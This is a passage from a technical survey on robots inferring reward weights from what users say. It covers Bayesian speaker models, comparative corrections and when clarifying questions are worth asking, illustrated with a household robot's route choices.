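Of the methods that use code or numbers people can inspect, choosing weights is by far the fastest. It also limits the harm from some mistakes, because a weight-conditioned policy has been trained on every balance of its objectives. A bad weight vector therefore usually selects a behaviour the policy has already learned, whereas a wrong sign in new reward code can train a policy to seek collisions. Choosing weights still does not guarantee safety, since a car crashed while merging in the test by Martinez-Baselga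 and colleagues.

One advantage of slow training is that a policy trained on generated code spends its first hours in a simulator, where people can watch it and reject it. A new weight vector, by contrast, can reach a moving robot within seconds, before anyone has seen its effect. Watching the simulation only helps if someone looks for the right faults, and a success rate alone would not have revealed the unsteady door.

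The faster language models of 2026 would shorten the writing and reviewing but not the training, which takes most of the time. Designers can avoid frequent retraining by generating rewards rarely and selecting weights often. For the household robot, a language model could write a noise component once. The designer could check it, add it to the other five objectives and train a new policy on random weights for all six. After that, "be quieter" would take effect in seconds, and the user could see the weight given to noise.

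None of the experiments described here tested this combination on a robot. An engineer would also have to supply a noise estimate, as with the planner in *Hey Robot!*. ERFSL can at least reveal a missing input like this, because when the environment lacks a variable that a component needs, GPT-4o may make one up and ask the user to supply it.

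## Inferring a range of possible weights from what someone says

The translators described so far return a single answer, although most instructions fit many weight vectors. A translator can instead treat the instruction as evidence and calculate how probable each weight vector is. Bayes' rule gives

p(w | utterance, context) ∝ p(utterance | w, context) × p(w).

The prior, p(w), is the probability of each weight vector before the user speaks. The likelihood, p(utterance | w, context), is the probability that a user with weights w would say those words in that situation. Multiplying the two and scaling the results to sum to 1 gives the posterior, the robot's updated belief about the weights.

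### One instruction and three possible users

Suppose the user cares only about speed, only about quiet, or about both equally, and the robot assigns each possibility the same probability. The user then says, "Go the long way round." The likelihoods in the table are invented.

| User | Weight on speed | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 1 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Quiet only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
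| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.31 |

Because the priors are equal, dividing each likelihood by their sum, 1.3, gives the posterior. The user who prefers quiet is now the most probable, but the other two are still possible.

The same words can also be uninformative about the weights. If a crowd in the hall makes the long way the fastest route as well as the quietest, all three users are equally likely to ask for it. The likelihoods are then equal, so the posterior is the same as the prior, and the robot learns only which way to go.

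When the user speaks again, the old posterior becomes the new prior. If the user asks for the long way again on a second trip and the likelihoods stay the same, the probabilities become 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20. This calculation treats the second request as independent evidence, so it overstates how much the robot learns from someone who repeats a phrase out of habit.

A ranking such as "quiet matters most" is a simple case of the same method. If the likelihood is equal for every weight vector that fits the words and zero for the rest, a uniform prior gives a uniform posterior over the third of the triangle described earlier, where quiet has the largest weight. For most other remarks, the designer needs a speaker model, which predicts what people with different weights would say.

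### Learning from praise, advice and commands

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built a speaker model for free-form feedback. In their online game, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes. A teacher who could see each object's value, from −10 to 10 points, then sent the learner chat messages. An object's colour determined whether its value was positive or negative, and its shape determined how large the value was. The researchers used 36 versions of this scheme, so different teachers had different "preferences".

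In the first experiment, 104 pairs of people played ten levels each. Teachers praised or criticised the learner in 63% of the episodes ("Not a good move"). They described the objects in 34% ("I think Yellow is bad") and said what the learner should have done in 6% ("Top left would have been better"). They tended to start with descriptions and move on to praise as the learner improved.

The model treats the tone of a message as a noisy measurement of the weights:

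sentiment = f·w + noise.

The vector f records what the message is about. For praise or criticism, it counts the objects the learner has just collected. For advice about where to go, it counts the objects in the suggested corner of the screen. For a description, it marks the features the teacher named. A ready-made tool scores the message's sentiment, and the model rescales that score to between −30 and 30.

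The learner can infer a weight more precisely from a message that names the object than from general praise. At the start, the model estimates every weight as 0, with a standard deviation of 5. The message "The light-blue squares are high valued", which has a sentiment of 13, raises the estimated weight on those squares to about 12.7 and cuts its standard deviation to 0.7. Suppose instead that the learner has collected equal numbers of two kinds of object and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which has a sentiment of 17. Both estimates rise to about 16.3, but their standard deviations fall only to 3.6, because the praise would also make sense if one kind were valuable and the other nearly worthless.

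These figures also show the model's faults. The estimate of 16.3 is above the game's highest possible value of 10, and a standard deviation of 0.7 after one message barely allows for the possibility that the teacher was careless or sarcastic.

Sumers and colleagues compared three learners. The literal learner uses only the calculation above. The pragmatic learner adds two assumptions about how people talk. The first is that teachers like whatever they mention in a neutral tone, such as "pink circles". The second is that teachers mention whatever matters, so after each message the learner makes a second update, with a sentiment of −30, for every feature the teacher left out. The third learner is a small neural network that predicts the weights from the words and the objects collected. They trained it on 388 episodes from the first experiment, swapping the colours and shapes to create more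 examples.

Another 148 people then each taught one of these learners. The table gives scores as a percentage of the highest possible score.

| Learner | Live teaching | Replayed messages from the first experiment | Descriptions only, from many teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 | 40.6 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 | 58.2 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 25.3 | 53.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | – | – |

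The pragmatic learner came close to human performance, even though the human learners could see their scores and the artificial ones couldn't. It led the literal learner by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The network and the literal learner showed no clear difference in live teaching. The network handled negative descriptions badly, probably because its training data contained few of them.

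The rule about unmentioned features suits this game better than it would suit a household robot. It gives those features a sentiment of −30, which marks them as bad rather than unimportant. This does little harm in the game, because the learner has time to visit only one corner and needs only a few good objects. But if a user talks only about speed, the rule could give safety a negative weight, and the robot would gain reward from collisions.

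### What a request for a flight reveals

A request for one action can also be evidence about what the person will want later. Suppose a traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be the most expensive of three. The wording suggests that the traveller cares about the airline and might still prefer a cheaper flight if JetBlue offered one. A booking system that used only the choice might instead infer that the traveller likes expensive flights.

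In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) combined both kinds of evidence. They gave each "user" hidden weights on eight flight features, including price, airline and number of stops. The user saw three flights and described the best one to an "assistant". In each later round, with three new flights, the assistant could either guess the best flight, gaining 25 points if right and losing 100 if wrong, or give up 20 points for another description. Users therefore had a reason to reveal general preferences as well as identify a flight. The games produced 2,568 messages.

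The speaker model is a mixture:

p(utterance | w, flights) = α × p_action + (1 − α) × p_reward.

The action term is the probability of the words if the user is trying to get the flight they prefer among the current three. The reward term is the probability of the words if the user is describing their weights, whatever flights are available. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the two terms count equally.

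The mixture lets the robot learn from the user's wording in the crowded hall, where the choice of route is uninformative because the long way is best for all three users. "Take the quiet way" refers to the same route as "Go the long way round", so the action term might be 0.3 for each user. But someone who cares only about speed would seldom describe a route as quiet. If the reward terms are 0.02 for the speed-only user, 0.5 for the quiet-only user and 0.26 for the balanced one, the mixed likelihoods are 0.16, 0.40 and 0.28. With equal priors, the posterior is 0.19, 0.48 and 0.33.

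To test the inferred weights, Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 new sets of three flights and checked how often the weights gave the user's true favourite the highest score. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Evidence that the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The requested flight only | 52.8% |
| What the words reveal about the weights only | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| For comparison: three of the eight weights known exactly | 60.2% |

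Most of the useful information was in the words, and adding the requested flight improved accuracy by a small but statistically significant 1.3 points. The wording helped most in the early rounds of a game. The choice of flight became relatively more informative later, because users kept mentioning the same strong preferences while each new choice provided evidence about all eight features.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether a speaker model, which represents how people choose what to say, was necessary. Two versions that predicted the weights directly from the words scored 53.6% and 52.7%, several points below the words-only version with a speaker model.

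These results probably come from unusually clear messages, because the researchers evaluated their models on the 91 games with the highest scores. Even so, the part of the model that matches words to flights identified the right flight only 74% of the time, and each mistake led to wrong inferences about the weights. A current language model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it would still have to determine whether "the cheap JetBlue flight" expresses a preference for JetBlue or just identifies the flight.

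### Instructions and descriptions

"Take the long way" tells a robot what to do now, while "I can't stand noise" applies to every later trip. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) call the first an instruction and the second a description. *How to talk so AI will learn*, their paper, studies when each is more useful to the listener.

In their task, a guide advises tourists who pick mushrooms. Green is worth 2 points and blue −2, spots are worth 1 and stripes −1, and red or solid mushrooms get nothing for those features. A spotted green mushroom is therefore worth 3. The guide sees the first patch, which contains three mushrooms, but not the patches that the tourist will visit later. The tourist picks one mushroom from each. If the tourist visits H patches, the value of a message is

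(1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in later patches.

Suppose the first patch contains a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a striped red one worth −1 and a solid blue one worth −2. If told "Take the spotted red one", the tourist earns 1 point there. In later patches, this instruction helps only when a spotted red mushroom is available, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the tourist picks at random, so the average reward in later patches is 0.25. If told "Green is worth 2", the tourist has to guess in the first patch because it has no green mushrooms, but earns an average of 1.28 in later patches.

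| Patches visited | Value of "Take the spotted red one" | Value of "Green is worth 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Most people seemed to understand this. Sumers and colleagues (2022) analysed messages from 99 participants who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting two or four.

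A listener can reverse this reasoning to find weights that would make the guide likely to choose that message. The answer depends on how far ahead the guide was thinking. If the guide was considering only this patch, "Take the spotted red one" means this mushroom is better than its two neighbours. If the guide was thinking about several patches, the message suggests that such mushrooms are worth finding elsewhere too. The researchers compared listeners that made different assumptions about H. They also let each listener keep learning from its own picks and measured its total regret.

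| Listener | Average reward in later patches | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Receives no advice | – | 12.14 |
| Takes messages literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes the guide considers one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes the guide considers four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the true number | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the number from the message | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Always picking the best mushroom would earn 1.75 on average. Inferring H worked about as well as knowing it, because the type of message was a clue to how far ahead the guide was planning. An instruction suggests the guide is thinking about the current patch, and a description suggests the guide is thinking beyond it.

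The improvement over the literal listener came entirely from instructions, where inference raised the average reward by 0.42. Inference lowered the reward by 0.07 for descriptions. In the speaker model, guides exaggerate if this would lead tourists to better mushrooms, for instance by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1. Nearly all participants told the truth, so discounting their numbers was a mistake.

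For a household robot, H corresponds to the number of decisions it will make before anyone checks on it. A user standing beside the robot has good reason to say "left here", and the robot should be careful about applying that to other rooms. Someone about to leave the robot alone for a week would do better to describe what they care about. However, participants chose their messages from menus of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions, so the experiment shows how people choose between the two kinds of message, but not how well a listener could interpret free speech.

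### Acting on a belief about the weights

A robot that has a range of possible weights must still choose one route. Suppose it has updated its belief after "Go the long way round" and then makes another trip to the kitchen without a new instruction. It has the original three routes: A is fast and loud, C is slow and quiet, and B is between them in both speed and noise.

| Route | Score if the user wants only speed (probability 0.08) | Score if only quiet (0.62) | Score if balanced (0.31) | Expected score |
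|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.77 |

A robot that maximises expected value takes C. As with the rankings discussed earlier, only the mean weights matter under linear scalarization, because

E[w·V] = E[w]·V.

The mean weights here are 0.23 for speed and 0.77 for quiet, and a robot certain of those weights would also take C. Keeping a distribution over weights therefore doesn't make a robot cautious if it simply maximises expected value. Lin and colleagues used the mean weights to choose flights.

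A cautious robot needs an additional rule. It could choose the route with the best worst case. That is B, which scores 0.7 for every user, while C scores 0 for someone who wants only speed. This rule ignores the probabilities, so it would choose B even if only one user in a million wanted only speed. A milder rule subtracts some multiple of the standard deviation from each expected score. For C, the standard deviation is 0.32, so subtracting a quarter of it lowers the score to 0.69, just below B's 0.70. The designer has to choose the size of this penalty, because the robot can't infer from the user's words about speed and quiet how much risk of a misunderstanding the user would accept.

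Hedging also requires a middle option that scores well enough. If B scored only 0.4 for every user, as in the version of the example where no weights select it, C would still rank first under the same penalty. With a non-linear formula for combining objectives, such as Chebyshev scalarization, the spread of possible weights can matter even without an explicit penalty.

In the learning experiments of both studies by Sumers and colleagues, the learner instead draws one weight vector at random from its belief and acts as if it were correct. In the kitchen example, the robot would take A on 8% of trips, B on 31% and C on 62%, for an average score of 0.71. That is lower than C's 0.77, but trying different actions can produce feedback that improves later choices. This rule suits a ten-round game better than a house at midnight, where one noisy trip through the hall could wake the child.

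The robot can also ask the user a question. If the answer revealed which of the three users it had, the robot could take that user's best route and expect a score of 0.91. Asking could therefore raise the expected score by up to 0.14 on this trip, and the answer might also help on later ones. A robot that was certain of the mean weights would expect no gain from asking, so this decision does depend on the whole distribution. This calculation assumes a perfect answer, and the robot still has to find a question that the user can answer easily.

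None of the three studies tested a cautious rule or let the learner decide when a question was worth the interruption.

### When the right explanation is missing

Bayes' rule divides probability only among the explanations the designer included. If the user asks for the long way because someone has just mopped the hall, the robot in the example still concludes that the user probably wants quiet. Repeating the request would make the robot more confident, because none of the three candidate users cares about wet floors. A wider set of weights for speed and quiet wouldn't correct the mistake.

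*From Weights to Words* (2026) offers a partial solution with a system that discovers the dimensions of people's preferences from data instead of starting with a fixed list. After a person chooses between two options, the system displays its tentative conclusions in plain language, and the person can confirm, remove or change them. These edits shift the prior for the next estimate of the weights. If a robot displayed "You prefer quiet routes", the user could say that the real reason for the choice was a wet floor. An engineer would still have to give the robot a way to measure wetness, as with noise.

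The small size of the tasks is another reason for caution. The learners chose from 124 combinations of objects, from three flights, or from three mushrooms, while a moving robot has far more options and must predict the results of each. The researchers also assigned the preferences, which let them measure accuracy but made the problem easier. People who are given a list of weights know exactly what they want, but a user at home may not have decided how much delay they would accept for a quieter trip.

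### Language models as speaker models

A speaker model for everyday speech has to assign probabilities to an almost unlimited number of sentences. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls it "not feasible" to specify directly how people produce such sentences. Its system learns from spoken comments that accompany a physical correction, such as turning a car's steering wheel. One language model call identifies the objectives that the comment concerns. A second call proposes a change μ to each weight, with a confidence in that change. The system treats μ as a noisy measurement of the change the user wants, with a variance σ² that shrinks as the confidence grows.

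If Δ is the amount by which the correction changed an objective, and the prior variance of its weight is 1, the update is

new weight = old weight + (σ²Δ + μ)/(σ² + 1).

With a confident reading of the words (σ² = 0.1), the weight moves by 91% of μ plus 9% of Δ. With a doubtful reading (σ² = 10), the percentages are reversed. "Stay away!" beside a cone and a puddle should therefore have less influence than "Stay away from the cones", and the robot should rely more on the direction the user steered. The prior variance is much smaller for objectives the comment doesn't concern, so their weights stay close to their old values, which is safer than the −30 update.

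In a simulation with a robot arm, combining words with corrections reduced the error in the weights to 0.044, from 0.102 with corrections alone. This 56% reduction is smaller than the "over 70%" in the abstract, although the reduction reached 87% in one driving scene. A version that updated the weights from the words alone did equally well in simulation, but its language model also received a description of how the correction had changed each objective.

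In a simulator test with 15 non-expert drivers, the system that combined words and corrections learned more accurate weights than versions that used only one of them. The drivers often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any single objective. When one driver said "stay away" while mistakenly steering towards the obstacle, the system avoided a large wrong update. As in the earlier studies, the researchers showed the drivers which behaviour to teach.

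Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the language model's confidence is a good guide to how often it is right, but they didn't test this separately. If the model is wrong with high confidence, the formula discounts the mistake very little. They also used a fixed list of objectives, and their robot plans with only the most probable weights, so it doesn't use the remaining uncertainty to hedge or ask for clarification.

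Another approach keeps the original form of Bayes' rule and has a language model estimate the likelihoods. *Where and What* (2026) does this for shopping conversations. For each item, the model estimates how likely the customer's words would be if they liked the item and if they disliked it, and the ratio of the two shows which explanation fits better. A robot designer could ask for similar estimates for each of the three users in the kitchen example. This avoids listing every possible sentence, but the result depends on how accurately the model predicts what people say, and a shopping system provides no evidence of its accuracy for reward weights.

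Language models can also try to do the whole calculation themselves. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without specific training often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models on examples of better reasoning and concluded that the models could apply the skill in new domains. The models in this work infer preferences from the options users choose over several rounds, so it doesn't directly test inference from what users say.

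A model that recommends the right option may still have the wrong belief about the user. In the kitchen example, C has the highest expected score for any mean weight on speed below 0.3, whether the robot is nearly certain of the weight or very unsure. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) therefore separately examines the trained models' recommendations, their probabilities for each option and their internal beliefs about the user. A robot that hedges or asks questions also needs accurate beliefs, because it uses them to decide when it doesn't know enough to act.

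## Corrections, comparisons and clarifying questions

A user who has watched the robot make one trip can say "quieter than that". Unlike "be quiet", this gives the robot a reference point, so it doesn't have to guess how quiet it must be. In the kitchen example, route A is fast and loud, C is slow and quiet, and B is in between. "Be quiet" could mean B or C, but if the robot has just taken B, "quieter than that" can only mean C.

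If V is a route's vector of returns, a user who asks for more of objective i has in mind a route with

Vᵢ(wanted) > Vᵢ(shown) and w·V(wanted) > w·V(shown).

The inequality for Vᵢ describes the behaviour the user wants, and the weighted sums limit what w can be. The table shows the limits on the weight for speed if the user knows which routes are available.

| Route the robot took | Remark | Possible weights on speed |
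|---|---|---|
| A | "Quieter than that" | Below 0.7 |
| B | "Quieter than that" | Below 0.3 |
| B | "Faster than that" | Above 0.7 |
| C | "Faster than that" | Above 0.3 |

The same words rule out 30% of the range after A and 70% after B. But users often don't know the alternatives. Someone with equal weights might be imagining a route slightly quieter than B and almost as fast. If no such route exists, this user would prefer to stay with B, and a robot that concluded the weight was below 0.3 would be wrong. The robot could avoid this mistake by describing C before taking it.

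### Cutting the weight space or taking a step

A choice between two routes gives a similar limit without any words. If the user prefers B to A, then

w·(V_B − V_A) > 0.

In the kitchen, V_B − V_A is (−0.3, 0.7), so the weight on speed must be below 0.7. With three objectives, each answer cuts the triangle of possible weights along a straight line. Suppose one route earns 0.5 more for quiet than another, 0.6 less for speed and the same for distance from people. A user who prefers the quieter route must weight quiet at least 1.2 times as heavily as speed, but the answer doesn't show how either compares with distance. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that each such answer constrains only one linear combination of the rewards.

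People sometimes choose the route they like less, so most systems treat an answer as making some weights less probable, without ruling any out. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the user picks B is 1/(1 + e^(−β w·(V_B − V_A))), where a larger β means more consistent choices. With β at 10, a user whose weight on speed is 0.5 picks B 88% of the time, and one whose weight is 0.69 picks it 52% of the time.

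A simpler translator changes the weight by a fixed step after each remark. If the weight on speed is 0.65 and each "quieter" subtracts 0.1, the first three remarks leave the robot on B. The fourth lowers the weight to 0.25 and sends it to C. A larger step can skip the route the user wants. From a weight of 0.75, a step of 0.5 takes the robot from A to C, and a request for more speed then returns it to A, so alternating between the two requests never reaches B.

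A robot that treats the same remarks as limits avoids both problems. When the user responds to A with "quieter than that", the robot limits the weight to between 0 and 0.7, and the midpoint of 0.35 selects B. If the user still wants less noise, the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.3, and the midpoint selects C. Unlike the fixed step, this method requires the robot to predict the returns of the alternatives.

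### Corrections that change a cost map

*Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) turns corrections into additions to a planner's cost function. A neural network takes an image of the scene, the robot's position and the user's sentence, and produces one map that gives a cost to each position and another for speed. The planner adds these to its existing costs. For a request such as "go to the left of the bottle", the planner ignores its original goal until it reaches the new one. It applies requests such as "stay away from the bottle" for the rest of the task.

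Sharma and colleagues mainly tested whether corrections could help a stuck robot arm. The planner failed on 6.4% of simulated tasks because it moved the arm straight toward the goal and the arm got stuck behind objects. One correction led to success on 81% of these tasks, and two did so on 93%. On the real arm, the system followed 17 of 20 instructions with new wording, but only 4 of 10 that referred to objects missing from its training data.

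These figures show that a sentence can help a planner find a path, but they are weaker evidence about trade-offs. The researchers call "stay away" a constraint, but in the planner it is a cost that falls steadily with distance from the object, so a short enough detour can still outweigh it. Requests about speed don't use the reference point either. In the training data, every "slow down" has the same value in the speed map, whether the robot was moving fast or slowly. As in the later *NORM-Nav*, a correction can apply to a particular object.

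### Learning a reward from comparative remarks

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, trained a system on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence about how the second differs from the first, such as "move closer to the cube". One network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers φ. A language model called T5 turns the sentence into a list ψ of the same length. Training makes ψ point in the direction from the first trajectory to the second by minimising

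−log σ(ψ·(φ₂ − φ₁)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). On new examples from two simulated tasks, the direction was right 84.9% and 82.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

When a user watches a trajectory and says "move farther from the stove", the system adds ψ to φ to get the position of an imaginary, improved trajectory. It then trains another network, the reward, to score the improved trajectory higher than both the one the user saw and those that other remarks would have produced. The comparison with other remarks uses the user's choice of topic, since someone who could have asked for any change probably asked for the one that would help most.

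The objective a user complains about doesn't necessarily have the highest weight. The simulated users in this work tended to mention the objective with the largest weighted gap, wᵢ(Vᵢ* − Vᵢ), where V* belongs to the best trajectory and V to the one shown. Suppose a kitchen user has weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on quiet, and the robot takes A when B would be best. The weighted gap is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for quiet and 0.6 × (−0.3) = −0.18 for speed, so the user asks for less noise. A translator that gave quiet the higher weight because of this request would get the order wrong.

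The method also can hardly take a shorter step for "a bit farther" than for "much farther". Training pushes the length of ψ towards 1 for every sentence and keeps the length of φ at or below 1, so each remark moves the imaginary trajectory by about the distance from the centre of the space to its edge.

Yang and colleagues also tried using each remark only to pick a better trajectory from a fixed set, without learning a reward. The trajectories improved over 15 rounds but never reached the best available. Because each choice was based only on the latest remark, the robot could keep cycling between good trajectories, like the kitchen robot that alternates between A and C. Learning a reward from all the remarks is meant to prevent this.

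In the user study, ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan on a stove. Each person taught it once by commenting on single trajectories and once by choosing between two trajectories, with 20 queries per method.

| Measure | Remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Found it time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Found it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Found it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

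Average survey scores were 23.9% higher for remarks than for comparisons. Each query also took 11.3% less time, including typing, probably in part because people watched one trajectory instead of two. People gave higher ratings to the trajectories that the robot chose with the reward learned from remarks, and the difference over the whole session was statistically significant. The ratings for remarks fell between the fifth and tenth queries, which the researchers suggest could be due to chance or to people being more lenient at first.

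The study covered only success, speed and distance from the pan, and the instructions told participants to avoid the pan. It is therefore good evidence that remarks efficiently convey the direction of a preference, but weaker evidence that they convey how much speed someone would give up for distance. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) instead uses language to specify which features matter and demonstrations to set their weights.

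### When a question is worth asking

The robot can also ask before it acts. The value of a question is the expected improvement in the robot's choice:

value = Σₐ p(a) · max E[w | a]·V − max E[w]·V.

Here a is a possible answer, p(a) is its probability, and each maximum is over the available routes. The value is zero if the same route is best after every answer. The table applies this to three beliefs about the weight on speed, assuming that the answer would reveal the weight exactly and that every value in a range is equally likely.

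| Belief about the weight on speed | Routes that could be best | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65 | B | 0 |
| Anywhere from 0.68 to 0.72 | A or B | 0.005 |
| Either 0.1 or 0.9 | A or C | 0.20 |

A robot with the widest range, from 0.35 to 0.65, should not ask a question because it will take route B whatever the answer. With a range from 0.68 to 0.72, the answer could change the route, but the two routes score almost the same.

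The formula can also rank questions. In the previous section, "Go the long way round" left the robot with a probability of 0.08 that the user wants only speed, 0.62 that they want only quiet and 0.31 that they want a balance. Asking "Is speed all you care about?" is worth 0.08, and asking "Is quiet all you care about?" is worth 0.12. The second question provides most of the 0.14 that knowing exactly what the user wants would be worth.

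Many systems instead choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about w. *CRED* (2026) draws possible weight vectors from the robot's belief, plans a trajectory for each, and asks the user to compare the most informative pair. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues argue that this approach can waste questions on distinguishing between weights that produce the same behaviour. Their method favours questions after which the remaining plausible rewards agree about behaviour, for example by ranking trajectories in the same order. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% over the information-based method in learning rewards that transfer to new settings.

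Ellis and colleagues also describe an earlier approach that looks for the two plausible weight vectors that would cause the most regret if one were mistaken for the other, then asks the user to choose between the best trajectory for each. They consider it impractical when finding the best trajectory for arbitrary weights is hard, but a weight-conditioned policy removes much of this difficulty. A robot that doesn't need to ask in one house may still need to ask in the next. If the best route there changes at a weight of 0.5, the robot with the range from 0.35 to 0.65 should ask.

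### Robots that ask when they are unsure

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, tested a way for a robot to decide when to ask about its next action. In their system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four actions, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five options a probability. A method called conformal prediction then sets a cut-off, using about 400 example situations with known right answers. For a target success rate of 85%, the cut-off is low enough that the right action should be among those above it at least 85% of the time. If only one action is above the cut-off, the robot carries it out. If there are several, it asks the user to choose.

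In one experiment, a real arm sorted toy food for a simulated person with strong preferences for healthy items. The target was 75%.

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simpler set of likely actions | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asks | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Asking questions nearly doubled the success rate, and KnowNo needed fewer questions than the simpler method. But the robot still interrupted with a question in almost every trial. A better language model should make these questions less frequent. In a separate kitchen task, KnowNo asked 67% of the time with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5, both now several generations old. *LBAP* (2024) builds on KnowNo by also accounting for whether each action is feasible.

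KnowNo's rule would transfer poorly to reward weights, because it counts the remaining options and ignores how much they differ in value. A robot that had narrowed a weight to between 0.68 and 0.72 might still have two routes left, so it would ask a question even though the expected gain was only 0.005. KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that people answer faithfully.

Other recent systems penalize the robot for interrupting. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot asks only when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds a scaled interruption penalty. *PACT* (2026) scores a robot by dividing its accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that asks once at every step and is always right scores 0.5, less than one that never asks and is right 60% of the time. That ranking might be reasonable when the robot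 is choosing a mug, but not when it is carrying a knife past a child.

### Asking about the trade-off

These systems mostly ask what the user wants done. But to settle uncertain reward weights, a robot needs information about how much of one objective the user would give up for another. Recent work approaches this in stages.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start from demonstrations. If a person carries a cup at a different distance from a laptop each time, the distance may not matter to them, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations alone. It detects the variation, says that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that distance in mind. The researchers report that this method recovered the reward significantly better than random queries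 did.

The follow-up, Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features and starts over on the uncertain ones, so its questions concentrate on the uncertain ones. It can also explain to the user which feature to focus on. Twelve people tried the method with a simulated arm carrying coffee. This partial reset and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier and lowered the perceived workload.

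However, two participants had reservations about focusing on one feature. One wasn't sure how much priority to give it over the others, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance. Their reservations have a mathematical basis. If a user considers only distance, their choice between two trajectories depends only on the sign of w_distance × (difference in distance). The answer shows that more distance is better, but not how much speed it is worth. In simulations with one uncertain feature, rewards learned with explanations improved over the first few questions and then got worse, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's focus as the robot learns, but leave this to future work.

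Two studies outside robotics word clarifying questions differently. The trip-planning agent in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) can ask which direction a user prefers for one attribute and then how important that attribute is, but its instructions forbid questions that trade several attributes against each other. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a chat assistant offers two options with a benefit and a downside for each. A robot could similarly ask, "The hall saves 20 seconds but may wake the baby. Carpet or hall?" This wording suits reward weights better because it states the amounts at stake, while a user asked about "importance" has to guess the range.

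Some people may be unable to answer even a well-worded question. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that when objectives conflict, a person can rationally find two trajectories incomparable. They allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. In their framework, clear preferences are typical only when one trajectory is better on every objective. Such a preference doesn't help the robot find non-negative weights, because all non-negative weights would favour that trajectory. If so, people find it hardest to answer the questions that would reveal a trade-off, and forcing them to choose could give the robot a precise but meaningless limit on w.

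### What questions cost the user

Comparisons are physically easier than demonstrations. Merker and colleagues compared their participants' workload scores with those of an earlier group who had guided a real robot arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Total workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance. The scores were closer still when physical demand was excluded. Choosing between trajectories may therefore take as much thought as demonstrating one.

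Repeated questions could also lead to habituation, where people answer without thinking. If half the answers to "Is quiet all you care about?" are coin flips, the value of the question falls from 0.12 to 0.04. A robot that treats a "no" as certain then rules out the possibility that the user wants only quiet, although there is still a 35% chance of this. The user studies of Yang and colleagues and Merker and colleagues were too short to show how people answer after months of questions at home. Until someone measures this, a designer has good reason to set a high penalty for interrupting users about small trade-offs.

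The other difficulty is that a person may form a preference only when the robot asks. Someone who has never thought about how many seconds of delay a quiet trip is worth will still answer, and their answer could change if the robot mentions the baby first. This influence is not always bad, since hearing about the baby may help the user make a better decision, but it makes the answer weaker evidence of what they will want on another day.

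The method of cutting the weight space also fails when preferences change. If a user says "quieter than that" after route A, the weight on speed must be below 0.7. If the user later says "faster than that" after route B, the weight must be above 0.7, and no value satisfies both. Soft cuts would put the estimate near 0.7, where the robot is about equally likely to choose either route. If the user has changed their mind, the robot should give the newer remark more influence. If the user wanted quiet because a baby was asleep, and the baby is now awake, the robot should keep both remarks and apply each to the situation in which it was made.

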